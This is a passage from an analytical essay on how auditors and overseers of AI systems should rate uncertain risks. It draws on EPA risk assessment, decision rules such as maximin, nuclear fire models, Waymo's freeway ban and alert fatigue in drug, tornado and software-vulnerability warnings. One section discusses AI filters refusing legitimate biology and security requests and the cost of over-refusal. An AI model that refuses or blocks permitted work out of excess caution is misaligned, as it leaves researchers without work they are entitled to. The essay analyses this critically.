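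Choosing between the chemicals is harder when many people face the same uncertain risk. Among 100,000 people, A would cause about 10 cancers a year, while B has a 5% chance of causing 100 and a 95% chance of causing none. B is still better on average, but it could cause ten times as many cancers as A. Nichols and Zeckhauser doubt that 1,000 deaths in one accident are worse than 1,000 separate deaths, and argue that even if they are, this doesn't justify inflating the risk estimate.

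Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, argues that reasonable people can give worse outcomes extra weight without ignoring the better ones or changing their probability estimates. In one version, they weight the better outcome by the square of its probability. The 95% chance that B is harmless then counts as about 90%, which makes B as bad as 9.75 certain cancers, still slightly better than A. Someone who used the cube instead would consider B as bad as about 14 certain cancers and choose A. The two disagree about how cautious to be, but they can use the same probability estimate.

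Buchak also points out that such differences matter most for large, one-off gambles, because luck tends to even out over many gambles. An overseer therefore has less reason for extra caution when rating hundreds of minor faults than when a single fault could lead to an epidemic. Viscusi and Zeckhauser prefer the less certain of two equal risks, since people can learn more about it and change course. This reasoning applies to a drug whose side effects appear gradually, but not to a risk whose first clear evidence would be the catastrophe itself.

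Finkel objects to leaving all the caution to the decision-maker. A manager who receives only a central estimate can't tell how much margin to add, and a standard safety factor can add too little or too much. In the filter case, ten times the median is only about half the mean. But if better evidence reduced each input's 95th percentile to twice its median, ten times the median would be three times the 95th percentile of the risk. This is a good argument against reporting only a median, but a weaker one against Nichols and Zeckhauser, who want assessors to report a range of estimates with a probability for each, and managers to act on the mean.

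Finkel favoured adjusting the decision in one case. He thought the EPA should not have published a compromise between two incompatible theories of dioxin's potency. It could instead have openly relaxed the standard, if it could justify doing so on the grounds that its estimate might well be too high.

### When a rating triggers the response

Sometimes a rating has a fixed consequence, so whoever chooses the rating also chooses the response. Under OpenAI's framework, for example, a High classification meant that a model needed certain safeguards before release.

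Suppose a scheme has only two ratings, minor and serious, and a serious rating automatically triggers the response that costs 1. The auditor should then rate a fault as serious whenever the chance that it is serious exceeds 2%. The quantile formula gives the same answer. A miss costs 49 more than responding would have, and a needless response costs 1, so *k* is 49 and the auditor should rate at the 98th percentile. That percentile is in the serious band exactly when the chance that the fault is serious exceeds 2%. In such a scheme, rating high is how the auditor makes the right decision, so the objection to it is much weaker.

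Designers of a rating scheme can account for one error being worse than the other when they set its limits. If a 2% chance of a serious fault is enough for the top rating, an auditor can use a best estimate and still prompt the right response. An auditor who also leans high counts the difference twice. The NRC's colour limits, for instance, are meant to be compared with mean estimates. Auditors of AI systems need to know what their own limits already allow for.

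If the limits don't account for the harm a miss would cause and the auditor can't change them, rating high is defensible. The auditor should still record the best estimate, because people also use ratings to compare faults, and inflated ratings can put the faults in the wrong order. A procedure that separated the rating from the response would remove the conflict.

The 2% threshold also holds only if the response would prevent the whole loss. In the filter case, the developer has already repaired the fault, so a further response could only prevent other problems, such as similar faults. If that response would prevent only a quarter of the loss, the threshold rises to 8%.

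### When nobody can defend a probability

An auditor of an AI system may be unable to justify any probability. The article *‘We simply do not know’* borrows an example from the philosopher Jon Elster, in which a political scientist could state a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would act on it. Economists use the term Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, for cases where people can list the possible outcomes but can't say how likely they are.

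One rule for such cases, *maximin*, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It is implausible as a general rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* compares an option worth 7 or 6 with another worth 15 or 5. Someone who follows maximin picks the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, building on the work of John Rawls, therefore limits maximin to cases that meet four conditions:

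- Nobody can give reliable probabilities.
- The people deciding care little about any gains beyond the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

The last condition excludes far-fetched disasters. Hopster notes that another philosopher, Shue, calls it the "anti-paranoia requirement".

For the filter gap, an epidemic would clearly be unacceptable, and it is a realistic outcome if the model can help someone make a weapon. Whether the case meets the second condition depends on the response. Reading the logs requires giving up little, so maximin supports it, but withdrawing the model would deprive users of something they value, so Gardiner's argument doesn't clearly apply.

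This is also the main weakness of the argument. *‘We simply do not know’* points out that the advice is close to trivial if people care little about what they give up, since anyone would pay a dollar to avoid a possible catastrophe, whereas real disputes are about expensive precautions. The article also notes that two of the standard examples, nuclear power and genetically modified crops, now look badly out of date.

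Many governments have adopted a *precautionary principle*, which allows or requires action against possible harm before there is proof. Under its weak form, as in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures. Sunstein, in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, considers this form sensible but rejects the strong form, which requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He argues that the strong form forbids every option, including doing nothing. Banning nuclear power may lead to more coal burning. Delaying a new drug protects patients from its side effects but also denies them treatment. Similarly, withdrawing an AI model could drive its users to one with weaker filters.

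Gardiner's conditions answer part of this objection, because they support maximin only when it guarantees an acceptable minimum. If every option could end in disaster, the conditions aren't met and the overseer needs another method. The overseer could then compare outcomes without probabilities, by asking how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives and how much people would lose by preventing it.

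Partial knowledge can also be enough to make a decision. *'We simply do not know'* describes a regulation that costs $100 million and brings benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion, so it is worth adopting wherever the true figure lies. An auditor can use the same reasoning with probabilities. If experts agree only that the chance of a serious fault is between 3% and 30%, that justifies any response with a threshold of 2% and rules out any with a threshold of 40%. The auditor needs a better estimate only for responses with thresholds within the experts' range. According to the article, complete ignorance of the probabilities is rare, so this method should settle more cases than maximin.

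Cautious people can also disagree about which rule is the cautious one. In an example from the encyclopedia, a lake is dying and adding iron acetate might save it, but the chemical would harm animals that drink the water. The lake's death counts as a loss of 12 and the harm to the animals as a loss of 5. Under maximin, doing nothing is better, because adding the chemical could lead to both losses. Another rule, minimax regret, compares how far each option could fall short of the best choice in hindsight. Under this rule, adding the chemical is better, because it could fall short by at most 5, compared with 7 for doing nothing. *There is no core to precaution* argues that no single decision rule can capture what precaution means.

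Sunstein's *Maximin* (2020) calls the maximin rule generally a terrible idea for regulation, though attractive under certain conditions. But *‘We simply do not know’* concludes by supporting strong protective measures when a catastrophe is possible, its probability is unknown and waiting would be unwise. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) bases precaution on giving worse outcomes more weight, rather than on a dislike of unknown probabilities. On that view, an auditor's reason for caution is how bad the outcome could be, and that reason still applies once the probability is known.

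### Who decides how much evidence is enough?

Nichols and Zeckhauser's division of labour works best if assessors can produce an estimate without making value judgments, and philosophers of science have questioned whether they can. In 1953 Richard Rudner argued that evidence never proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Philosophers call the chance of such a mistake *inductive risk*.

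Contessa's *On the Mitigation of Inductive Risk* explains how Heather Douglas extended this argument to choices scientists make earlier in their research. For example, researchers checking rabbits' nerve tissue for damage can choose a method that makes them more likely to classify ambiguous samples as abnormal. Anthropic's staff faced a similar choice with the handful of ambiguous transcripts from its feedback platforms. Reporting a probability instead of a verdict helps, but someone still has to decide what counts as evidence.

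Even choosing a best estimate involves value judgments, as Finkel points out. The most likely value has the best chance of being exactly right, and the median is equally likely to be too high or too low, but neither accounts for the size of the error. An auditor who reports either one has judged which mistakes matter.

These judgments can accumulate. Contessa imagines researchers studying whether aluminium in deodorants causes Alzheimer's disease. Banning it would have few downsides, so they classify doubtful samples as abnormal. Their advisers, unaware of this, also lean towards caution when reviewing the studies. Contessa calls the result a precautionary cascade. The standard of proof ends up looser than any of them would have chosen, which may make it practically impossible to show that aluminium is safe. The same could happen if a tester counts a model's doubtful answers as dangerous,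 an auditor assumes the worst about its users, and an overseer adds a safety margin. This resembles compounding but is harder to notice because each person makes only one of the adjustments.

Openness about these choices helps, but Contessa doubts it is enough, because a single study involves more small decisions than any reviewer could follow. He would give the main responsibility for preventing cascades to the advisory committee at the end of the process, where the consequences of a mistake are clearest. In high-stakes cases, the committee should include experts from many fields and people the decision would affect. A cancer researcher studying the weedkiller glyphosate will readily think of the cancers a ban might prevent, but may overlook the ban's effect on food prices in poor countries.

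For AI findings, somebody similarly has to choose how much worse missing a real danger is than responding needlessly. The incentives that bias ratings would bias this choice too, with developers favouring a low figure and overseers a high one. Buchak argues that when people choose for others whose attitude to risk they don't know, they should presume as much caution as a reasonable person could have. That supports a fairly high figure, but a public body should set and publish it before anyone has a particular finding to rate. Under the EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, each developer chooses its own safety margin.

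## What does habitual over-rating cost?

An overseer usually has more findings than people to deal with them. Over-rating can lead the overseer to tackle faults in the wrong order, because raters seldom exaggerate every finding by the same factor. If they did, the overseer would worry more than necessary but would still get the order right. Nichols and Zeckhauser imagine two substances, A and B, where A is twice as dangerous as B. If an assessor overestimates A's risk twofold and B's tenfold, B looks two and a half times as dangerous as A, and an agency will control B first. If A and B are competing pesticides, restricting B also leads farmers to use more of A, so the total risk goes up.

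### Why the least understood risks rise to the top

Poorly understood risks leave more room for exaggeration. Nichols and Zeckhauser compare air bags with carcinogens. In the 1980s, two estimates of the lives air bags would save seemed very far apart if they differed by a factor of two, because accurate counts of road deaths limited the possible error. Estimates for carcinogens routinely differed by a factor of 100 or more. An agency that always picks the high end will therefore tend to rank the risks it knows least about highest, whether or not they are the largest.

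A queue of AI findings can go wrong in the same way. Suppose an auditor reports two faults that could lead to equally severe harm. One is an error in an AI agent's permissions. Good logs document the error, so the 95th percentile of its risk estimate is only twice the median. The other is the hypothetical filter gap, whose three inputs are poorly known and treated as independent.

| Added risk, per 100,000 | Permissions error | Filter gap |
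|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 | 1.9 |
| 95th percentile | 18 | 5.4 |
| Product of the inputs' 95th percentiles | 18 (one input) | 100 |

An auditor who multiplies bounds would send the overseer to the filter gap first, although the permissions error adds about five times as much risk on average.

Finkel conceded in 1994 that conservatism can put risks in the wrong order. He proposed keeping the level of conservatism roughly constant across assessments and calculating separate central estimates for ranking. In the table, the permissions error stays first when the auditor uses the true 95th percentile for both faults, which supports him. A lognormal risk's 95th percentile is at most 3.9 times its mean, so using it consistently can put a finding ahead of one that is somewhat worse, but normally not ahead of one with four times its mean risk. The large mistakes come from compounding, which inflates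 some findings far more than others.

Keeping the level constant is hard, as Finkel showed with an example in 1989. Assessors often assumed that the person most exposed to a factory's pollution lived at its boundary, downwind, 24 hours a day. That might be nearly true at one factory, while at another nobody might live near the boundary. If the estimated risks were 1 in 100,000 at the first and 1 in 10,000 at the second, the second would look worse even though its estimate relied on a less realistic assumption. An AI auditor who always assumes that a capable attacker was present makes the same mistake. The assumption may be nearly true for a public chatbot with millions of users, but it is far too pessimistic for an internal tool with forty users.

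Taking the worst of several results also penalises testing. Nichols and Zeckhauser point out that the EPA based its estimates on the most sensitive animals tested, so the bias grew with the number of species tested. If four independent tests are each as likely to read too high as too low, the highest will be too high about 94% of the time. Using the worst result makes sense for a jailbreak, since attackers will look for it too. But for a noisy measurement, such as a model's score on a small biology test, it makes developers that test more look more dangerous.

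Finkel's other reply was that best estimates misrank risks too. One risk can have a higher mean than another but a lower upper bound, and he thought no single ranking was correct. But an overseer who wants to prevent as much harm as possible with a limited staff has good reason to rank by the mean.

It is less clear how often such misordering changed a real decision. In the late 1970s the EPA gave high priority to benzene emissions from one type of chemical plant, using emission estimates about five times higher than its final ones. Nichols and Zeckhauser's most detailed case is the EPA's 1985 decision to reduce lead in petrol. Critics objected that refiners would replace the lead with benzene, a carcinogen. The EPA had extrapolated benzene's risk from workers who breathed concentrations more than 1,000 times higher than the public did. For lead, it had counted only harms documented at or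 near current exposures, and for heart disease only those in white men aged 40 to 59. These choices badly skewed the comparison against the lead rule, but the EPA still adopted the rule. Even the inflated estimate for benzene from service stations was under four cancers a year, while the lead rule might prevent 5,000 deaths. The case shows how such a bias could lead to a mistake, although here the true difference was too large for the bias to matter.

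### Did official estimates run too high?

Nichols and Zeckhauser showed that many of the EPA's individual assumptions were high. Finkel replied in 1994 that there was little empirical evidence that the resulting estimates were much higher than a 95th or 99th percentile, the usual benchmarks for reasonable caution. He thought the EPA's procedures might mix high, neutral and low assumptions. In 1989 he had mentioned two low ones: assessors commonly ignored chemicals that people inhale when hot tap water evaporates in the shower, and treated all humans as equally susceptible to cancer.

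Some assumptions that look absurd also have a defence. The EPA assumed that people are exposed to a local source of pollution for 70 years, although they typically stay at one address for only about seven. Finkel replied that someone who moves away from one factory may well move near another that emits the same or similar carcinogens. The seven-year figure was based on much more data than the 70-year assumption, but the data were on how long people stay in one house, and the EPA needed to know how long they breathe the pollutant.

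The most direct check compares predictions from animal tests with actual cancers in people. In 1989, Finkel reported that this comparison was possible for only about two dozen substances, including cigarette smoke and vinyl chloride. One research group had found that the conservative methods agreed fairly well, on average, with the potencies seen in humans. Finkel also cited an analysis of the solvent methylene chloride. The EPA had lowered its potency estimate ninefold, but government researchers calculated that a true 95th percentile might have required raising it by half.

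This is evidence against the charge that official estimates were generally far too high. It is weaker evidence about misordering, because estimates can be right on average while some are ten times too high and others ten times too low. The two dozen substances are also unusual because researchers had reliable data on the cancers they cause in people. They can't show whether the same methods exaggerate the danger of chemicals known only to cause tumours in rats. In 1994, Finkel himself described the debate as far from resolved.

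He had another argument for starting high, which doesn't depend on the estimates being accurate. He and others on the committee believed that, over the previous decade, much more research had gone into theories that would lower risk estimates than into theories that would raise them. For example, more scientists had looked for doses below which a chemical is harmless than for chemicals that are more harmful in combination. If the agency starts with a high default, this research will gradually bring the estimate down towards the truth, whereas few people with money have a reason to prove a low default wrong.

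The argument fits AI developers well. After a filter gap, the developer has the logs and transcripts, and a high initial rating gives it a reason to share them. If the rating were low, it would do better to say nothing. But the overseer must be willing to lower the rating when the evidence is good. Finkel accepted that researchers might not bother to look for evidence that the EPA had overstated a risk if the agency seemed uninterested in it. Another danger, which he did not develop, is that if developers investigate only the assumptions that make them look bad, they will correct those that overstate the risk and leave those that understate it, and the estimate could end up below the truth.

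### Masking in nuclear fire models

Uneven caution can also mislead people about a single system. If analysts use pessimistic assumptions for one part of a risk model and realistic ones elsewhere, that part will dominate the total and draw attention away from worse weaknesses, an effect engineers call *masking*.

There has been a long dispute over whether fire models for US reactors overstate risk. A 2004 rule change let operators base their fire protection on risk models, most of which followed guidance that the NRC and an industry research institute published in 2005. In the applications for 20 reactors, fire made up about 70% of the estimated core damage frequency on average. The industry thought this was far too high.

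Saunders and Burns (2014), in *Characterizing Fire PRA Quantitative Models*, recalculated the fire risk at three plants. They began with the original guidance, then replaced assumptions they thought overstated the risk, including those about how fast electrical cabinets burn and whether a fire brigade can stop a fire from spreading through a room. The estimates fell by up to a factor of about ten. Assuming smaller cabinet fires that did not damage nearby cables reduced the estimate by 34% to 72%, depending on the plant.

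Realistic assumptions also changed the ranking of the weaknesses. At one plant, a single room full of electrical equipment accounted for about half the fire risk under the original guidance, but other locations mattered more under realistic assumptions. In another comparison, a scenario involving a temporary fire source, such as materials brought in for maintenance, rose from about 5% of the risk to about 40%. Its share could rise this much without the scenario becoming more dangerous. If the total risk fell from 100 to 10, for example, the scenario's own risk would fall from 5 to 4. Conservative assumptions had greatly inflated the estimates for other scenarios, which hid the importance of this one.

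Masking can even make a finding look less serious than it is. Suppose analysts assume that any fire in a room destroys both of the pumps there, and an inspector then finds that the barrier protecting the second pump is missing. The calculated added risk is zero, because the analysts had already counted that pump as lost in any fire. Saunders and Burns warn that conservative fire models can make calculations of added risk too high or too low.

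An auditor can do the same with the filter gap. If the auditor assumes that a working filter stops 10% of attackers when it stops 90%, the gap looks one-ninth as serious as it was. Because pessimism about the baseline lowers the severity rating, an auditor who wants a high rating can't simply choose the most pessimistic value for everything.

There is reason for some caution about the industry's figures. Saunders and Burns worked for ERIN Engineering, a consultancy that had developed one of the methods they tested. That method reduced the estimated fire risk at one plant by 65%, and the NRC had declined to endorse it for regulatory use. Saunders and Burns also applied optimistic assumptions where testing was unfinished, and called the result a "lower bound".

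In *Fire PRA Maturity and Realism*, four NRC staff members (Siu, Coyne and colleagues) replied to the wider criticism by comparing the models with what had happened at real plants. No fire has ever damaged a US reactor's core, so they used fires that could have led to core damage, weighting each by its estimated chance of doing so. The result depended almost entirely on one event, the 1975 fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama. Experience suggested a somewhat higher risk than the models did if that fire was included, and a much lower risk if it was left out. The staff thought that leaving it out was probably closer to the truth, because plants had greatly improved their fire protection since. They found "mild support" for the view that the models overestimated the risk, but could not say by how much.

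They rejected one industry argument, that fires had become rarer and older fires should count for less, because later data had disproved the trend. This affects only a small part of Saunders and Burns's result, since the lower fire frequencies had reduced their estimates by 21% to 25%.

The NRC staff's evidence on masking is mixed. Most of the scenarios the models ranked highest resembled real fires. But in three recent models, fires in the yard outside the plant, where the large transformers stand, were the largest or second-largest contributor to the estimated risk. Operators reported about 50 such fires between 1985 and 2012, and analysts judged none of them a significant step towards core damage. The three models also implied that fires would shut down a reactor about once every ten years, roughly three times as often as they actually did.

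Siu and colleagues also found omissions that lowered the estimates. The models left out several fires at once and a fire together with an explosion, though both had occurred in real incidents. The two sides agreed that the totals were probably too high and disagreed mainly about how much. An operator who divided the total by ten would still have no estimate for a second fire.

### Planning for a single worst case

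Planning for a worst case can narrow preparation even when that case is severe enough. Before Covid-19, the British government planned for emergencies using a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each type of risk. According to a summary by NHS Providers (2024), the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* (2024) found that the government had relied too much on one scenario, pandemic influenza, and had concentrated on coping with the disease's impact instead of preventing its spread.

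Someone who starts by assuming a huge number of infections will plan for hospital beds and burials, and may never ask whether the infections could be stopped. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended assessing a wider range of scenarios instead of relying on single worst cases.

The inquiry criticized the use of only one scenario, and a single best estimate could have been just as narrow. A government that planned only for an average influenza season would have been even less ready. An auditor assessing the filter gap who considers only a pandemic might recommend measures against expert virologists and overlook a less skilled person trying to make a toxin, who would need different help from the model and leave different traces in the logs.

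### Legitimate requests that filters block

If a severe rating leads a developer to tighten its filter, the filter will also block some people with good reasons to ask, as Anthropic expected with Claude Opus 4. Biologists study dangerous viruses to make vaccines, and security engineers write attack code to test their own systems.

The relevant harm is the extra refusals that the rating causes, just as the relevant risk is the risk that the fault added. Suppose legitimate users send a million biology requests a month, and tightening the filter raises the share it wrongly blocks from 1% to 3%. The rating then causes 20,000 more refusals a month. This is an irritation if most of those users can rephrase the question or prove who they are, but it may be much worse if a vaccine team loses weeks.

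Even a single refusal can be hard to classify. The chikungunya request that Anthropic blocked, for example, was on a topic that can interest both vaccine researchers and attackers. A developer that counts every blocked request as prevented misuse will never record a legitimate request as wrongly blocked, however strict its filter becomes.

### Waymo's freeway ban

Restricting a technology can also push people towards a more dangerous one. Nichols and Zeckhauser observe that regulators often require proof that new products are safe without assessing the risks of the products these would replace. Driverless cars are a rare case in AI where both sets of risks have been measured, at least roughly.

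On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety" (ABC News, *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*, 2026). On November 5, three of the cars had entered a closed work zone on Route 101 near Burlingame and put workers at risk. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo replied that neither incident had caused a collision or an injury.

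The DMV had more evidence than these two incidents. Potter writes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo had paused freeway rides in May over the same problem, and in June told federal regulators about more than a dozen incursions into closed work zones. It later resumed the rides, and the cars drove into a work zone again. Since the repair hadn't worked, a best estimate would also have put the chance of another incursion high. It was still uncertain how often an incursion would end with a car hitting someone.

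The ban was also fairly narrow. Waymo could still drive on ordinary streets and test on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel. It can resume freeway rides once it shows that its cars detect and respond safely to work zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo chose to extend the pause to its other freeway markets, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority.

The possible harm is that some passengers will now travel with human drivers. Waymo claims that its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, reports the company's estimate that this amounts to 841 fewer such crashes over 271 million miles. Together, the two figures imply about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers and 0.7 for Waymo. At those rates, every million miles moved from Waymo to human drivers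 would add about three injury crashes.

That figure is probably too simple. The comparison is Waymo's own, and Loupia cautions that the results depend on the method. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often, with 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). But the advantage varied a lot by city. It was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and only 35% in San Francisco, the city closest to both November incidents, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, adds that crash data for driverless cars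 are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers.

An average over all of Waymo's driverless miles is also weak evidence about freeways, and even weaker evidence about work zones. Some passengers will take a Waymo by a slower route on ordinary streets, so human drivers won't replace every lost freeway mile. And the DMV wanted to protect road workers, who gain little from passengers having a safer ride. To find out whether the ban prevents more injuries than it causes, the DMV would need crash rates for Waymo and human drivers on the same freeways, an estimate of the danger to workers, and data on how the passengers travelled instead.

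## Do people stop heeding severe ratings that usually prove unfounded?

People tend to respond less to warnings after many have proved unfounded or unimportant, which is called *alert fatigue*. If an overseer's severe ratings usually turn out to be wrong, developers may start to ignore them, including the few that are right. Rating high could then protect the public less than rating at the best estimate, even though it flags more of the serious faults.

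Suppose an overseer has 1,000 findings, of which 10 are serious, and could rate them either way:

| | Rating high | Rating at the best estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Serious faults flagged as severe | 10 | 7 |
| Other faults flagged as severe | 200 | 20 |
| Share of severe ratings that are right | about 5% | about 26% |

If developers act on every severe rating, rating high is safer because they fix ten serious faults instead of seven. If they act on only a fraction *h* of the severe ratings, they fix 10*h* serious faults on average. Rating high is then safer only if *h* is above 70%, assuming developers would still act on every best-estimate rating. If they would act on only 90% of the best-estimate ratings, the threshold drops to 63%.

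Developers who run out of time can fall below 70% without losing any trust in the overseer. A team that can deal with 100 findings has time for all 27 best-estimate flags. With 210 flags, it can act on fewer than half, and it will fix about five serious faults if it chooses at random.

But people rarely choose at random. A developer who quickly checks each flag might correctly dismiss 190 of the 210 and still fix all ten serious faults. The important figure is therefore the share of *justified* warnings that people act on, which can be high even when they ignore most warnings.

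### Drug alerts in hospitals

When a doctor prescribes a drug by computer, the software may warn that the drug could interact dangerously with another the patient takes. The doctor can change the prescription or override the alert, and the software logs the choice.

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers 24,849 such alerts from 2009 to 2011 at primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals, which had already screened out many unimportant warnings. Prescribers accepted 40% and overrode the rest. The researchers examined eight overrides by each of the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often, and judged 68% of these overrides appropriate. The other 158 put patients at risk of harm such as a sharp fall in blood pressure or heart damage.

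These figures allow a rough estimate of the share of justified alerts that prescribers heeded. If 32% of all overrides were inappropriate, prescribers wrongly overrode about 19 of every 100 alerts. If the 40 they accepted were all justified, they heeded 40 of 59 justified alerts, or about 68%. That is just under the threshold in the invented example, but the true share could easily be lower, if some of the accepted alerts were unnecessary, or higher, if prescribers who overrode fewer alerts also chose better.

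A much higher override rate doesn't necessarily mean that people miss more justified alerts. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers at a large teaching hospital overrode 88% of 38,409 "very severe" alerts between 2019 and 2021, but pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change in only 3.2% of those. One combination of two kinds of blood thinner caused half of the alerts, and the software did not account for individual patients' heart readings. The same calculation suggests that prescribers heeded about 81% of the justified alerts, or 68% if only half of the alerts they accepted were justified.

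Physicians sometimes heed an alert that they override. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that physicians at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts in 2020. In 60% of the overrides, they said they would monitor the patient or adjust the dose as recommended. If they did, they heeded the warning even though it was logged as overridden.

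Doctors ignore most alerts, often with good reason, and still miss some that matter. This doesn't show that unfounded alerts caused them to miss the important ones. To test that, a hospital would have to vary the number of unfounded alerts and see whether the same doctors responded differently to justified ones.

### Tornado warnings

Tornado warnings come closer to such an experiment because false alarms are more common in some parts of the United States than in others. In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter used these differences in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, a statistical analysis of tornadoes since 1986. They found that, other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people where a higher share of warnings were false alarms. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries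 by 14% to 32%.

Such an increase in deaths could result from slightly fewer or far fewer people heeding warnings, depending on how well sheltering protects them. Suppose 70% of people normally take shelter, and sheltering reduces their risk of death by 90%. A 29% rise in deaths would then mean that 58% took shelter, a drop of about a sixth. If sheltering only halves the risk, the same rise would mean that 32% took shelter, a drop of more than half.

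Surveys have given mixed results. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor et al., 2015) found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take protective action. But *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), which covered more than 4,000 people in the southeastern states, found that neither a county's actual share of false alarms nor its number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. Respondents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were, and their impressions of the false-alarm rate bore no relation to the actual rate where they lived. People who haven't noticed how often warnings are wrong have little reason to stop heeding them. An AI developer is more likely to notice, since it investigates each finding itself.

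About three-quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms, which is close to the 74% false-alarm rate for best-estimate ratings in the invented example. The tornado studies therefore provide little evidence about what happens when 95% of warnings are wrong.

Forecasters have nevertheless accepted missing more storms to reduce false alarms. In 2017 The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reported that they had raised their threshold for issuing a warning, although their skill had not changed. Simmons saw merit in the higher threshold, despite the danger of missing a tornado.

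### Severity scores for software flaws

Software security is the closest parallel to rating AI findings, because analysts rate the same flaws both conservatively and by best estimate, and the ratings can be compared with real attacks. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures catalogue lists publicly disclosed flaws, known as CVEs. Most also receive a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Under its rules, analysts assume a reasonable worst case when they set the base score. Cisco Talos, a security research group, points out that the score measures only how bad a flaw could be in theory. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) instead estimates the probability that attackers will exploit the flaw within 30 days.

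*Introducing EPSS v4* (2025), from Empirical Security, the company that supports EPSS, compares the two on about 239,000 flaws. The company's website gives separate figures for the stricter rule of fixing only flaws with a CVSS score of 9 or more.

| Rule for what to fix | Share of all flaws flagged | Share of exploited flaws caught | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS 7 or higher | 50.7% | 74.6% | about 6% |
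| CVSS 9 or higher | 14.4% | 40.4% | 9.5% |
| EPSS, set to catch about as many as CVSS 7 | 6% | about 75% | 47% |

A flag from a CVSS threshold of 7 is right about as often as a high rating in the invented example. Rating high caught every serious fault in that example, but the CVSS threshold flags half of all flaws and still misses a quarter of those that attackers go on to exploit, because the damage a flaw could do is only a rough guide to whether anyone will attack it. EPSS catches about as many exploited flaws with less than an eighth of the flags, so it would protect at least as well even if people heeded every flag under both rules.

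Suppose a company has time to fix only 6% of all flaws. If it picks them at random from those with a CVSS score of 7 or more, it will fix about 9% of the exploited flaws, compared with about 75% if it picks them using EPSS.

This comparison overstates the case for best estimates in general. The company was evaluating its own product, and EPSS uses far more information than CVSS, including evidence of about 12,000 flaws exploited every month. Nobody has comparable data on exploited faults in AI safeguards. The percentages also count every exploited flaw equally, whether the attack defaced a website or shut down a hospital. An auditor worried about a rare catastrophe would need to multiply the probability by the harm.

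EPSS has since improved. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that the version released in June 2026 scored 0.633, up from 0.514 for the previous version, on a test where random guessing scores about 0.025 and a perfect model scores 1. A CVSS threshold of 7 still flags more than half of all flaws.

### What AI has done to the number of warnings

Published CVEs for 2026 passed 100,000 on November 13, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). If half of them score 7 or more, that is over 150 severe ratings a day, although no single organisation uses all the affected software. Serious flaws in well-known products increased even more steeply. Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026) counted about 1,500 high and critical flaws published by notable organisations in June, more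 than 3.5 times the monthly record before Anthropic announced Mythos in April.

AI didn't cause all of this. Jerry Gamblin's *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* traced almost all of the excess in the first four months to two organisations that had greatly increased their reporting. By November, however, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck attributed most of the surge to people using AI to search for flaws.

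It is less clear how many of the extra warnings matter. In July, APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) summarised an analysis that found the number of exploited flaws largely flat, which would mean that a growing share of warnings were unimportant. Later data differ. Woollacott reported in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) that Google had found an increase of almost 100% in exploitations, and VulnCheck's figures, which KIberblick cites, show the exploited share holding steady at about 1.4%. If that is right, the warnings are no less accurate than before, but there are twice as many of them, including twice as many that people need to act on. People also have less time to respond, because the median time between publication and exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026.

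Since October 26, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, have accepted private reports only of flaws rated high or critical in severity. Reports of lesser flaws, which had made up over 90% of submissions in recent years, now go on a public list where more people can help. This keeps the maintainers' attention on severe ratings, but it also gives anyone who wants to report a flaw privately a reason to rate it higher.

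Filippo Valsorda, a former leader of the security team for the programming language Go, used to teach new colleagues that they must respond promptly to every vulnerability report. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026), he argues that this no longer makes sense, because anyone can now use an AI model to find possible flaws, and the hard part is working out which are real. He considers reports from strangers about as informative as a model's raw output.

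In these cases, experienced people clearly decided to give some warnings less attention, mainly because there were many reports and sorting them took work, rather than because they resented past false alarms. The effect for an overseer could be much the same, since a correct severe rating can be overlooked among the others either way.

### Losing confidence in the overseer

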